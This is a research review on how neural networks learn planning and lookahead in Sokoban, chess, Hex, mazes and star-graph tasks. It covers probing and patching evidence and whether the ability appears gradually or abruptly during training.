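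Transformers such as Leela's network also have a fixed number of layers, so they may resemble the ResNet more than the DRC in this respect. But attention can carry information across the whole board in one layer, while a convolutional kernel reaches only neighbouring squares, so a layer of Leela's network doesn't correspond to one step of a route.

There is less evidence from other games. Guez and colleagues' design also did well at grid navigation, a puzzle about opening boxes in the right order, a small version of Pac-Man and several Atari games, but they measured only its performance. Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of plan representations in the Pac-Man network. Sokoban may be an unusually favourable case, because a route has an obvious start and end and each push changes only neighbouring squares.

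### How this differs from textbook search

A textbook search has a representation of complete positions, a model of how actions change them, a method for choosing which position to explore next, and a value for identifying the best plan. The Sokoban network has a counterpart to each of these, but some are only partial.

The network's kernels contain part of a model of the game, since they encode where a box lands after a push and which pushes are impossible. The network extends all its routes at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets, rather than exploring one position at a time. It stores directions for each square of a single board and doesn't appear to keep a separate copy of the board for each future it evaluates.

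The biggest difference is in how the network chooses a plan. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. The thinking time that a level required also didn't match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value.

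The path channels partly overturn that conclusion, because they can hold two routes at once and the stronger one suppresses the other. But a route's strength isn't a measure of how good it is, and the network normally takes short routes only because they connect sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this on a level where a box could reach its target by a route of 7 squares or one of 13. When they set the network's memory so that both routes were two squares short of completion, the network took the longer one. It took the shorter one when the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two.

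The network does search, in that it holds competing plans and selects one, but it selects through a race between them, whereas a textbook algorithm would compare their lengths. Whether this makes it an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense depends on how explicit its objective has to be. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that it is one, and that the path channels act as a learned value function, since targets produce positive values, obstacles produce negative ones, and both spread along routes. The evidence for internal selection is strong, but the claim about an objective is more debatable, because the preference for short routes exists only in how fast they grow, and the network doesn't represent it anywhere as a quantity to maximize.

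The account also leaves some behaviour unexplained. The player sometimes starts on one box, switches to another and then returns to the first, and nobody knows what triggers the switch. Moving the player or changing an obstacle by a single square can alter the plan for no apparent reason. When Bush and colleagues opened a shorter route by removing a wall partway through a level, the network sometimes switched to it and sometimes kept its old plan. In one level from the 2024 study, the player tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target, a mistake that a systematic search would rule out.

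## Planning across training time and network size in game-playing networks

To find out when a network began to plan, researchers have to test checkpoints from earlier in its training or compare networks of different sizes. The most direct evidence comes from Bush and colleagues, who tested checkpoints of the Sokoban agent whose plans they could read and change.

### The Sokoban agent's first 50 million steps

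Bush and colleagues took three measurements at each of the agent's 50 early checkpoints, which cover the first fifth of its training:

- **Plan representations.** They retrained the probes for the player's steps and for box pushes on each checkpoint. The score was the F1 score averaged over five answers (up, down, left, right and never). A probe that always answers "never" is right about most squares but scores badly.
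- **Plan refinement.** They measured how much the probes' scores improved between the first and the last of the 15 ticks in five idle moves.
- **Benefit from thinking time.** They counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent failed normally but solved after standing still for five moves.

The plan representations largely formed in this first fifth of training. They improved slightly after that, as probes scored somewhat lower at 50 million steps than on the finished agent. The ability to refine plans also appeared early. Checkpoints with better plan representations gained more from thinking time, and this held for all three layers. Checkpoints that refined their plans more also gained more from thinking time.

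This limits how long the main rise can have taken, but it doesn't show how steep the rise was. A steady climb over 50 million steps and a jump within two million would both count as "early", and only the jump is clearly abrupt. The slight improvement over the remaining 200 million steps is gradual in either case.

### Why arriving together doesn't reveal the shape

The main result from Bush and colleagues is a correlation across checkpoints between the probe score and the number of extra levels solved. They plotted these two quantities against each other, not against training time, so the plot can't show how quickly either one changed.

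| Training steps (millions) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: probe score | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Agent A: extra levels solved | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Agent B: probe score | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Agent B: extra levels solved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Agent A improves steadily and Agent B improves abruptly, but all their points lie on the same straight line, so both correlations are perfect. A gap in the middle of the line would hint at a jump, but a jump needn't leave a gap. With a checkpoint every million steps, a rise lasting ten million steps (4% of training) would put about ten points in the middle of the line.

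The correlation is also only modest evidence that the plans cause the benefit. Most things about a network improve during training, so any two will correlate across checkpoints of a single run. The refinement measure strengthens the evidence because it tracks what the agent does with the extra time. Steering each checkpoint would strengthen it more, but Bush and colleagues steered only fully trained networks. We therefore know that plan representations appeared early, but not when the agent's behaviour came to depend on them.

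For both measures, part of a rise in the probe score could also come from the agent's behaviour becoming more regular. The probes predict the agent's own future behaviour, which is hard to predict from anything when the agent is barely trained. A probe trained on the raw board at the same checkpoint would show how much of the rise this explains.

The benefit from thinking time doesn't have to grow with planning ability, as two other agents that Bush and colleagues trained illustrate. One runs a single layer nine times per move, while the other runs nine layers once each. Both do nine rounds of layer computation per move, and five idle moves give each 45 more.

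| Agent, after 100 million training steps | Unseen levels solved | Extra medium-difficulty levels solved with five idle moves |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, nine ticks | 84.9% | 0.8% |
| Nine layers, one tick | 94.2% | 5.3% |

Probing and steering found plan representations that affect behaviour in both agents. The nine-layer agent takes more moves to arrive at a plan, so it has more to gain from extra thinking time. The single-layer agent may have nearly finished planning by its first move, or it may make mistakes that more time can't fix. A checkpoint that benefits little from thinking time could therefore be a poor planner, or it could plan fast enough to finish before it moves.

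### AlphaZero's burst of chess knowledge

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) provides the best record of how a chess network changes during training, and it covers much more than lookahead. It studies DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Like Leela's full engine, AlphaZero combines a network with a search program, and the network learns to imitate the search's choice of moves.

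McGrath and colleagues examined the network without the search, across a million training steps. They trained probes for more than a hundred human chess concepts at every layer of many checkpoints, using positions from human games. The positions and correct answers stayed the same, so changes in the network's own play can't raise the probes' scores, as they can in Sokoban.

Many concepts became easier to decode from around step 32,000, about 3% of the way through training. The network's choice of moves changed rapidly at about the same time.

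| Change | Training steps |
|---|---|
| The network's evaluation comes to depend on the value of the pieces | 10,000 to 30,000 |
| Standard opening moves gain most of the probability | 25,000 to 60,000 |
| King safety, threats and mobility begin to affect the evaluation | From about 32,000 |
| Probes learn to reconstruct the chess engine Stockfish's score for a position | 16,000 to 128,000 |

Some of these changes were rapid. The network adopted the most common first move, advancing the king's pawn two squares, within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of training. The combined probability of Black's four standard replies to it rose from 20% to 80% between steps 25,000 and 60,000. The reconstruction of Stockfish's score took longer, about 11% of training.

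McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network learned openings only after it roughly knew what the pieces were worth, because until then it couldn't benefit from the small advantages a good opening brings. Self-play may then have sped up the change. The network learned from games played by recent copies of itself, which the training program replaced every 1,000 steps, so better opening moves would soon have produced better games to learn from. McGrath and colleagues expect that the change would have started at a different time with a different replacement rate. An abrupt change in behaviour can therefore depend on how developers organise training as well as on what the network has to learn.

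None of the changes in the table requires lookahead. A network can memorize an opening move, and Stockfish's score in this study came from a formula applied to the current position, without a search. Mobility and threats depend only on which moves are available now.

One concept that comes closer is whether the opponent could give checkmate with a single move. Probes decoded it well, and their accuracy rose throughout the network's layers. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network performs at least one move of lookahead instead of leaving all lookahead to the search. They found another hint of this in the fully trained network. Among the positions where the probe's estimate differed most from Stockfish's score, twelve had estimates that were too favourable to White, and in all twelve White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a pending capture because its search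 will find it, but the AlphaZero network apparently took the capture into account.

Both findings rest on probes alone, so they are weaker than the chess evidence from patching. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may have detected something that usually accompanies a concept instead of the concept itself. A network could also recognise many one-move mates by their pattern, as p.b. argued about longer ones. The burst around step 32,000 therefore shows when the network learned a large body of chess knowledge, but most of that knowledge involves no lookahead, so we can't treat the burst as the date when lookahead emerged.

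### Use before encoding in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and the first to build a chain connecting their two sides of the board wins. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) compared when an AlphaZero-style Hex agent encoded a concept with when it used that concept.

The simplest of the nine concepts Lovering and colleagues studied is the bridge, two pieces of one colour with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can keep the pieces connected by filling the other. For each concept, they trained probes on 2,500 boards with and without the pattern. As a control, they trained the same probes on boards whose cells they had rearranged in a fixed way. They then built 100 test boards on which the opponent attacks the pattern and the agent loses unless it replies correctly.

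Across about 20 checkpoints, the agent began to pass these tests about halfway through training. The search found the right replies before the network proposed them unaided. Test results also began to improve before probe results did, although both levelled off near the end of training. The two ladder concepts, which concern forced sequences along an edge, were an exception because probes could detect them easily from the start.

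Lovering and colleagues infer that the search finds the concepts first and the network learns them later by imitating the search. This order is the reverse of grokking, where the mechanism grows before the behaviour changes. But in Hex the early behaviour came from a search program outside the network, so a researcher who tested only the complete agent would have dated the network's ability too early.

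The ordering depends on the definition of first improvement, which was a 5% rise over the starting value. A 5% rise in test results doesn't necessarily represent the same amount of learning as a 5% rise in probe accuracy. The correct reply also began to stand out from the alternatives well before the agent chose it reliably, so the tests, which recorded move choices, detected the change late.

These concepts concern future moves but don't require the network to look ahead. A player could discover the bridge by finding a reply to each of the opponent's two attacks, but a player who has memorised the pattern gets the same answer without doing so. Here, the search looked ahead and the network could store the results.

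Lovering and colleagues also divide the patterns into "short-term" ones, which the final layers encode best, and "long-term" ones, which the middle layers encode best. They describe this as a difference between short-term and long-term planning. But the labels depend only on whether the pattern is already connected to the edges of the board, so that using it wins the game, and not on how many moves ahead the network computes.

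### Networks of different sizes

Lovering and colleagues took their agents from a 2021 study in which Andy Jones trained Hex networks of many sizes and found a mathematical relationship between compute, board size and playing strength. Four of these agents show that playing strength may depend little on the number of layers. All four searched 64 positions per move, and Lovering and colleagues list how often each won as Black against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of this size.

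| Layers | Neurons per layer | Games won as Black |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | 92% |
| 4 | 512 | 92% |
| 8 | 512 | 92% |
| 8 | 256 | 77% |

Black can always win with perfect play, so these agents were close to the best possible result. A two-layer network can compute far fewer dependent steps in sequence than an eight-layer one, but the two did equally well with a search program attached. The narrow eight-layer network did worst. These results don't show that the deeper networks could look further ahead internally.

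Jones also found that an agent with more training compute can reach the same strength with less search compute, and vice versa. The AlphaZero results suggest that one way this works is by training the network to concentrate its probability on fewer moves. Before training, the network spreads its probability evenly over White's 20 possible first moves, an entropy of log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. After a million steps, the entropy in three training runs was between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, which corresponds to about seven or eight equally likely moves.

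Suppose that a search tries b moves at every turn and can afford N positions. Its depth d is then roughly

d = log N / log b

With the 800 simulations per move that AlphaZero used in training, a search that considers 20 options at each position reaches a depth of about 2.2 moves, while one that considers 7 reaches about 3.4. Reaching 3.4 moves with 20 options would take about 30,000 simulations. These figures are only illustrative, because real tree searches don't spread their effort evenly and the number of plausible moves varies during a game. But they show how training can make an agent look further ahead by making the network better at ruling out bad moves, even if the network itself does no lookahead.

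This exchange can be smooth even if a network's internal lookahead appears abruptly, because a little more training narrows the options slightly and lets the search go slightly deeper. A smooth curve for the whole agent is therefore poor evidence that anything inside the network developed gradually.

### Why playing strength is a poor guide

Lookahead is hard to infer from the results of games between AlphaZero checkpoints. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared 100 games from each of three pairings before seeing the other findings. He thought the 32,000-step checkpoint beat the 16,000-step one mainly because it better understood what the pieces are worth. He judged the 128,000-step checkpoint much better than the 64,000-step one at telling which attacks would succeed. That improvement could come from deeper calculation or equally from better judgement of king safety.

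Kramnik also suspected that the program learned tactics, which depend on short forcing lines, before it learned positional play. McGrath and colleagues tested this with 1,000 games per comparison from each type of opening.

| Checkpoints compared | Elo gain in tactical openings | Elo gain in positional openings |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 to 64,000 steps | 365 | 343 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 steps | 152 | 123 |

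The gains were slightly larger in tactical openings, but the difference was small compared with the overall improvement. Both players used the search, with about a second per move, so the ratings combine any improvements in how well the later copies judged positions, how deep they let the search go and how much they looked ahead inside the network.

Testing a chess network without a search algorithm rules out only one explanation for stronger play, the search itself. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer on Stockfish's evaluations to play without search, and assembled 10,000 Lichess puzzles to test such networks. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's network, also playing without search, solves 88.6% of these puzzles. A larger or better-trained network could improve on that score by storing more patterns, judging positions more accurately or looking further ahead.

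A missed puzzle doesn't show that lookahead is absent either. In 97% of the "forgotten puzzles", Leela estimated higher winning chances after the correct move than after the move it chose, so comparing those two positions would have been enough to prefer the correct move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the full engine on these puzzles, it found the solutions given enough search, but it needed more search with the last layer's move probabilities than with those from the layer before. On puzzles the network already solved, the last layer's probabilities made the search more efficient.

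So changes that raise a network's overall strength can make its lookahead less visible in some positions. If something similar happens during training, a later checkpoint could play better than an earlier one and look ahead just as far, but still miss puzzles that the earlier one solved. A rating curve would show the improvement but not the missed puzzles.

### Dating lookahead in chess

So far, these chess studies haven't combined causal tests with coverage of training. Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues patched or removed parts of Leela networks after training. McGrath and colleagues followed AlphaZero through training, but they used probes and records of its moves, not causal tests. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* varies the skill level in a network with fixed weights, so it doesn't show how the ability formed.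 None of these studies shows whether the causal effect of future moves grew gradually or appeared within a short stretch of training, or how it changes with network size.

The missing experiment would repeat the patching test at many training checkpoints, or on a series of networks that differ only in size. Choosing the puzzles would be difficult. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved confidently, and an early checkpoint would solve few of them. If researchers selected new puzzles for each checkpoint, later checkpoints would face harder puzzles, and the results would mix the effects of changes in the network with the effects of changes in the puzzles.

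A fixed set of puzzles avoids this but makes small patching effects at early checkpoints hard to interpret. Sandmann and colleagues found somewhat smaller effects on forgotten puzzles and attribute this to the low probability Leela assigns to the correct move, which leaves less for an intervention to reduce. A weak early checkpoint would have the same limitation, so a small effect there wouldn't prove that it doesn't look ahead. It would help to compare the effect of patching the future move's square with the effects of patching other squares at the same checkpoint, since a low starting probability should shrink them all.

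The researchers would also have to patch squares instead of relying on one attention head. L12H12 carries information about future moves in the finished network, but a different head may have done so earlier in training. If a test followed only L12H12, this function could seem to appear suddenly when it had moved from another head.

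## Mazes and graph path-finding with controlled search depth

Mazes and graphs give researchers more control over search depth than chess puzzles do, because a program can generate as many as they need and, in the simplest graphs, set exactly how far ahead a network has to look. Researchers can also train small networks on them from scratch and observe whether the ability to look ahead develops during training.

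### Holding a map of the maze

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained transformers to solve mazes written as text. The input lists the pairs of neighbouring cells that have no wall between them, in random order, and then names a start and a target. The network writes the route one cell at a time. Each cell has an arbitrary label, so the network has to learn the grid's layout from examples.

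The analysis focuses on two networks. The smaller, with 1.2 million parameters, was trained only on corridors without forks, and the larger, with 9.6 million, on mazes with forks. For each cell and direction, a separate probe was trained to predict whether there was a wall. Each probe used the activations at the marker just before the route, where the network has processed the whole maze but not yet produced any of the answer. In the larger network, the probes got more than 90% of the walls right and were most accurate at layer 2 of 12. The outer walls are always present, which slightly inflates that figure.

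The larger network therefore holds a map of the maze, but this does not mean it has worked out a route. The table shows how the two networks did on 6 × 6 mazes with forks.

| | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| First step of the route correct | 67% | 87% |
| Random cell inside the route correct, given the route so far | 92% | 99% |
| Route ends at the target | 95% | 99% |
| Whole route correct | 24% | 82% |

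Both networks do worst on the first step. Inside a corridor, the next cell follows from the last two, and the smaller network has an attention head that picks out the cells connected to the current one. At the start, the network has to choose an exit without any previous steps to follow. On its own kind of maze, which has no forks, the smaller network got 97% of the cells inside a route right but only 72% of first steps. Cells in these mazes have at most two exits, so guessing would get at least half of the first steps right.

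Both networks sometimes jump through walls to reach the target, so reaching it is not evidence of planning either. When Ivanitskiy and colleagues gave the larger network 7 × 7 mazes, 98% of its routes ended at the target but only 30% were legal.

### Editing the map

Probes can't show whether a network uses its map. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two larger networks, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their mazes. Attention heads in the first layer of both networks gather the two cells of each connection at the semicolon that follows it in the input. To find the activity that represents each connection, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set.

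They then switched on the feature for a connection that the maze didn't have. In 35% of cases, the 96.6% network then planned its route as if the connection existed. Switching features on generally worked better than switching them off, partly because the removal tests used mazes with one more connection than the mazes this network was trained on, and it couldn't solve those even without an edit. Yet it could often handle an extra connection when the researchers added it to the activations instead of the text. Its difficulty with longer lists therefore seems to come partly from reading them, not from finding a route.

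These edits show that the route depends on the map, but not whether the network computes the route before taking the first step or chooses each step as it goes. Spies and colleagues scored the route as a whole, so a network that detected the new opening only once it was next to it could also have passed. A stricter test would add a connection far along the route and check whether the first step changes.

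### A sharp rise that dates the map

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also trained probes on checkpoints from throughout training. In the larger network, the map became easier to decode during the same periods when maze-solving improved most sharply. They compare this to grokking. The smaller network never developed a clear map.

This is closer to abrupt emergence than anything Bush and colleagues reported for Sokoban, but the sharp rise was in the network's map of the maze. Maze-solving could have improved at the same time because the network now represented which cells were connected, without any change in how it chose between exits. The evidence that the map matters in training is also only correlational. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call it suggestive, and some of the other networks they trained solved mazes well without a map that the probes could read.

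Route length in a maze is also a poor guide to how far ahead the network had to look, because a wrong turn may reach a dead end after one cell or after ten. A transformer cannot do extra computation on a large maze before its first step, as the recurrent Sokoban network does with extra ticks.

### The star graph

A star graph removes most of these complications. It has a centre and several branches of equal length, and the target is the node at the end of one branch. The task is to name the first node on the path from the centre to the target.

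Suppose the centre is node 5 and three branches leave it:

- 5, 8, 2, 6
- 5, 1, 9, 4
- 5, 3, 7, 0

The network receives the edges in shuffled order, not arranged into branches: 2–6, 5–3, 9–4, 5–8, 7–0, 1–9, 8–2, 5–1, 3–7. It also receives the start, 5, and the target, 4.

The first step can go to 8, 1 or 3, the nodes that share an edge with 5, the centre. Nothing near the centre distinguishes them, because each appears in exactly two edges, the branches are equally long, and the labels and their order are random. A network that uses only information near the centre can pick the correct one no more than a third of the time, on average.

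Working back from the target gives the answer, 1. Node 4 appears only with 9, node 9 otherwise appears only with 1, and node 1 appears with 5. A network could also start from the centre and follow all three branches at once until one reaches 4, but that takes more work.

The depth of the graph is the number of nodes from the centre to the target, not counting the centre. This one has a depth of three. At a depth of two, the answer is the node next to the target, so tests of lookahead start at a depth of three.

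A correct answer could come from following every branch from the centre, which is search, or from tracing back from the target, which is lookahead but not search.

### A failure at chance

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced the star-graph task to show that the usual way of training language models can fail to teach planning. The network must output the whole route, which in the example is 5, 1, 9, 4. During standard training, it predicts each token from the correct tokens before it. When it predicts the 9, its input already includes the 1, so it only needs to find the edge that leads on from 1. The same shortcut gives it the 4, so only the first step requires information from the target.

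This shortcut, the Clever Hans cheat, is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the network has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing more from the later nodes, so the first step is its only training signal for learning the whole backward trace.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba, a network with a different design. The networks learned their 200,000 training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs with d branches they chose the right branch about once in d attempts, which is chance. Training the networks that took less compute to train for up to 500 epochs did not produce the late jump seen in grokking. When the researchers supplied a random first step to check for the shortcut, nearly all the networks followed that branch to its end, even when it led away from the target.

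The same networks could learn the task if they wrote the route backwards, from target to centre, because each step is then a simple look-up. Hiding the earlier nodes during training also helped on some of the easier graphs. The network then learned the nodes nearest the target first, as it would if it were building the backward trace one step at a time.

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) replicated the failure of ordinary next-token training on the star graph, but found that networks trained to predict several tokens at once improved as the training data grew. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes the task as a standard example of one that next-token training can't teach, even with enough data.

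### Success with mixed depths

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) got nearly the opposite result on similar problems in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. They trained small transformers on directed graphs, in which each edge can be followed in only one direction, to name the next node on a path from a start to a goal. They measured difficulty by lookahead, which is roughly the number of steps the network has to search before it can tell the right path from the wrong ones.

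The choice of training graphs made a large difference. Randomly generated graphs rarely need more than one or two steps of lookahead, and a network trained on them did badly on graphs that needed more. The researchers therefore designed a set of graphs in which every lookahead from 1 to 20 was equally common and simple rules of thumb didn't help. A six-layer transformer trained on 883 million of these graphs was almost perfect at every depth. Another, trained only on lookaheads up to 12, could also handle 13 and 14 but nothing deeper.

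To find out how these networks work, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights and parts of the input and traced which changes affected the answer. They concluded that the network keeps a set of reachable nodes for every node in the graph and merges these sets layer by layer. In the example above, if the set for node 5 contains 9 and the set for node 9 contains 4, merging them adds 4 to the set for node 5. Each merge joins two stretches of path, so the distance covered can double with every layer, and six layers are more than enough for 20 steps.

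This path-merging algorithm explained the network's answers on almost all the test graphs, and the same analysis did not find it in an untrained network. The algorithm is closer to search than a backward trace is, because it computes which nodes can be reached from each node, including nodes that are irrelevant to the answer. But the merges often joined smaller sets than they could have. Training on lookaheads up to 12 did not require the most efficient merging, which may be why the network failed beyond 14.

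Saparov and colleagues trained 14 networks from different random seeds at each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Larger networks didn't do better, and letting a network write out intermediate steps of the search didn't solve the problem.

Size does help on some graph tasks, perhaps because they can be solved without search. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained transformers to learn one fixed graph from examples of which pairs of nodes had a path between them. Larger networks did better on grids, where comparing the coordinates of two nodes is enough to tell whether a path exists. They did not improve in the same way on graphs made of separate chains, such as a star graph without its centre, where there is no such shortcut.

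### Why the two results differ

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, set out to reconcile them. The original task was still unlearnable after 100 million fresh training graphs, even with just two branches and nine nodes in all. But a range of small changes made it learnable by an ordinary language-model design, at least on small graphs:

- hiding some of the earlier nodes in the answer during training
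- asking the network to rank all the remaining nodes of the route at each step, not just predict the next one
- choosing the target from anywhere on a branch instead of always the end
- mixing graphs with branches of different lengths

Some of these changes leave the Clever Hans shortcut available, so the shortcut can't be the whole explanation. Frydenlund argues that all the changes give the network easier versions of the same problem to learn from. If the target is sometimes two steps from the centre and sometimes four, a network that can trace back two steps already gets some answers right, and can build on that. Saparov and colleagues' mixture of depths also gave the network easier versions to learn from.

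Frydenlund's other results suggest that choosing a branch may not be the hard part. In one experiment, the network first had to list the start of every branch with its matching end. It learned to name the starts but usually couldn't follow a branch to its end, even though this involves no choice. The network learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty lies in reconstructing a chain from shuffled edges, and cautions against treating graph search as a stand-in for search in general.

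None of the changes worked reliably as the graphs grew. Success also depended on details unrelated to planning. For example, choosing the target from anywhere on the branch worked well in Frydenlund's set-up, but succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs when the data and input format matched the original experiment.

### How many steps networks discover unaided

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested how far a network gets without the easier problems that mixed-depth training provides. Each network trained on star graphs of a single depth. It had to output only the first node, which removes the Clever Hans shortcut because there are no later nodes to predict.

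They scored the networks by how far they beat guessing. With k branches,

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

so guessing scores 0 and a perfect network scores 1. They tested 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, and counted a depth as learned if the network was clearly above chance for at least one of these.

| Network | Training graphs for each setting | Deepest learned |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained from scratch (1.6 million parameters) | 100,000 | 3 |
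| Qwen 2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 3-8B, fine-tuned | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B, fine-tuned | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B, fine-tuned | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 100 | 5 |

The small transformer's success at three steps corrects the earlier impression of complete failure, but it is broadly consistent with the earlier results. Counted this way, the graphs on which Bachmann and Nagarajan measured first-step accuracy had a depth of four, as did the shallowest graphs Frydenlund tried. The small transformer also fails at four steps, and using up to 32 layers, more attention heads or a wider network didn't help.

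Large models gained more in breadth than in depth. The small transformer couldn't handle ten branches even at a depth of three, but all the fine-tuned language models could. A model thousands of times larger than the small transformer gained at most two steps of depth.

The individual results suggest the exact ceilings depend partly on luck. At five steps, Qwen 3-32B was nearly perfect with four or five branches but at chance with two, three or ten. GPT-4o solved graphs with ten branches but not with four. Nothing about the task makes four branches harder than ten, so a different random seed or a different sample of training graphs might well have changed which settings the models solved.

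At six steps, both models failed in all five settings. Six of the ten runs had succeeded at five steps, and ten failures in a row would be extremely unlikely at that success rate, so the drop is real. It doesn't show that discovery at six steps is impossible, because even if one run in ten succeeded, ten failures would happen about a third of the time. GPT-4o also had only 100 training graphs in each setting. Xu and colleagues doubt that more data alone would raise the limit, because larger datasets didn't fix the open models' failures and performance fell so suddenly from perfect to random.

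### A plateau, then a jump or memorisation

Xu and colleagues recorded the small transformer's accuracy and loss at every training update. Learning usually had two stages.

First, the network learned to name a neighbour of the centre. In the example, it would answer 8, 1 or 3 roughly at random. Accuracy levelled off at 1/k. This stage generally took longer with more branches, and the network never completed it with ten branches.

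At a search depth of three steps, accuracy then rose rapidly from chance to nearly 100% as the loss on new graphs fell sharply. At a depth of four, accuracy on new graphs stayed on the plateau. The loss kept falling on the training graphs but rose on new ones, which means that the network was memorising the training graphs. The fine-tuned language models showed the same two stages, and any failures came in the second.

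This is the clearest evidence so far that lookahead itself can emerge abruptly. The loss is continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump, and no gap between checkpoints was long enough to hide a gradual improvement. No local cue gives the answer, so a network that solves nearly every new graph must be using information from the far end of a branch.

Progress could still have been building up unseen, as it does in grokking. Xu and colleagues examined the transformer's attention, but only at the end of training. With three or more branches, successful networks concentrated their attention on the edges between the target and the centre. With four or five branches, there was a clear order, as early layers attended to the target and later ones to edges nearer the centre. Failed networks spread their attention evenly. Attention patterns don't prove what a network uses, but the same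 measurement during the plateau could show whether the backward trace formed gradually before accuracy rose.

Chance also affects whether a jump happens at all. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) trained diffusion language models on star graphs with five branches. These models fill in hidden tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right. Some runs of the same method solved the task while others stagnated. In the illustrated example, the successful run had learned to fill in the route backwards from the target, while the failed run guessed from the centre outwards. These models write down intermediate nodes, so they do not rely purely on internal lookahead, but they too had to learn the backward order on their own.

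### Why training on one depth favours a jump

In the star-graph task, the training signal is all-or-nothing as well as the score, which can make improvement really sharp.

Suppose a network carries out each step of the backward trace correctly with probability q, and guesses a branch if any step fails. Its skill on graphs of depth m is then q^m. A small increase in q raises skill by m × q^(m−1) times as much. Training adjusts weights according to slopes like this one, which indicates how strongly training reinforces a small improvement in a single step.

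| Chance of getting one step right (q) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, all graphs at depth 3 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| Slope, all graphs at depth 5 | 0.0005 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 3.3 |
| Slope, equal mixture of depths 1 to 5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 2.3 |

At depth 5, a network that can barely perform a step gets almost no extra reward for doing it slightly better. It stays on the plateau until chance fluctuations in training improve the steps enough. By q = 0.5, the slope is more than 600 times as steep, and each improvement speeds up the next, which produces a jump. If memorising the training graphs lowers the loss faster, the network may never make this jump.

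With mixed depths, the slope at q = 0.1 is about 500 times as large as with depth 5 alone. The first small improvements in the step already help on shallow graphs, and deeper graphs begin to contribute to the slope as the step becomes more reliable.

In real networks, different layers have different weights, so learning to perform a step in one layer doesn't automatically improve it in another. Bachmann and Nagarajan give a more severe version of the argument, in which each step could be any of C operations and a single wrong one makes the answer useless. A network that learns only from the first node then has to search C^m combinations for m steps. With ten operations, that means 1,000 combinations for three steps and 100,000 for five. Under certain assumptions, they prove that the learning time must grow exponentially.

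Both versions explain why depth is much harder to learn than breadth. An extra branch adds edges to read, while an extra step adds another operation that must be correct before training can reward any of the others.

Neither version shows that mixed depths make learning gradual. In Saparov and colleagues' experiments, which did mix depths, the loss often stayed on a plateau before the network found the full solution. Larger networks reached the plateau sooner but didn't leave it any more predictably. The test curves also can't show whether lookahead deepened one step at a time, because the random graphs used for testing mostly need only one or two steps. A separate curve for each depth would show this. If the argument is right, the curve for two steps should rise first, then three, then four, though each might still rise abruptly.

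### Discovering a strategy and executing it

The ceiling in Xu and colleagues' experiments limits the depth at which networks can discover a strategy, but they can often execute it at greater depths. After training on graphs of one depth, the strongest fine-tuned models stayed above chance on graphs up to three steps deeper. Strategies learned on five-step graphs worked on graphs of up to eight steps, though less reliably as depth increased. The same models learned nothing when trained directly on six-step graphs.

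When Xu and colleagues trained the language models to write out the backward trace before answering, the models learned to do so within about 20 updates and solved graphs 20 steps deep. The models can therefore follow the edges easily once they have learned the strategy and can write down each step.

The other experiment trained the small transformer to do the written steps internally. The transformer first learned to write the full trace, and the researchers then removed the steps from the training answers one at a time, starting from the target, until it output only the first node. With two branches, it solved six-step problems perfectly, twice the depth it had learned unaided. An eight-layer network can therefore represent a six-step solution that training on final answers alone did not produce. But with three or more branches, it still failed at four steps. With only two branches, a network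 can follow one and choose the other if the target isn't there, so the six-step result may depend on that easier method.

A model that has never discovered the strategy guesses among the neighbours of the centre. After learning the strategy at one depth, a model often makes a different mistake on deeper graphs, naming a node that is on the correct branch but too close to the target. This mistake accounted for 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors. In the example with nodes 5, 1, 9 and 4, it would mean answering 9. The model has traced back from the target but stopped too soon, perhaps because it learned to take a fixed number of steps.

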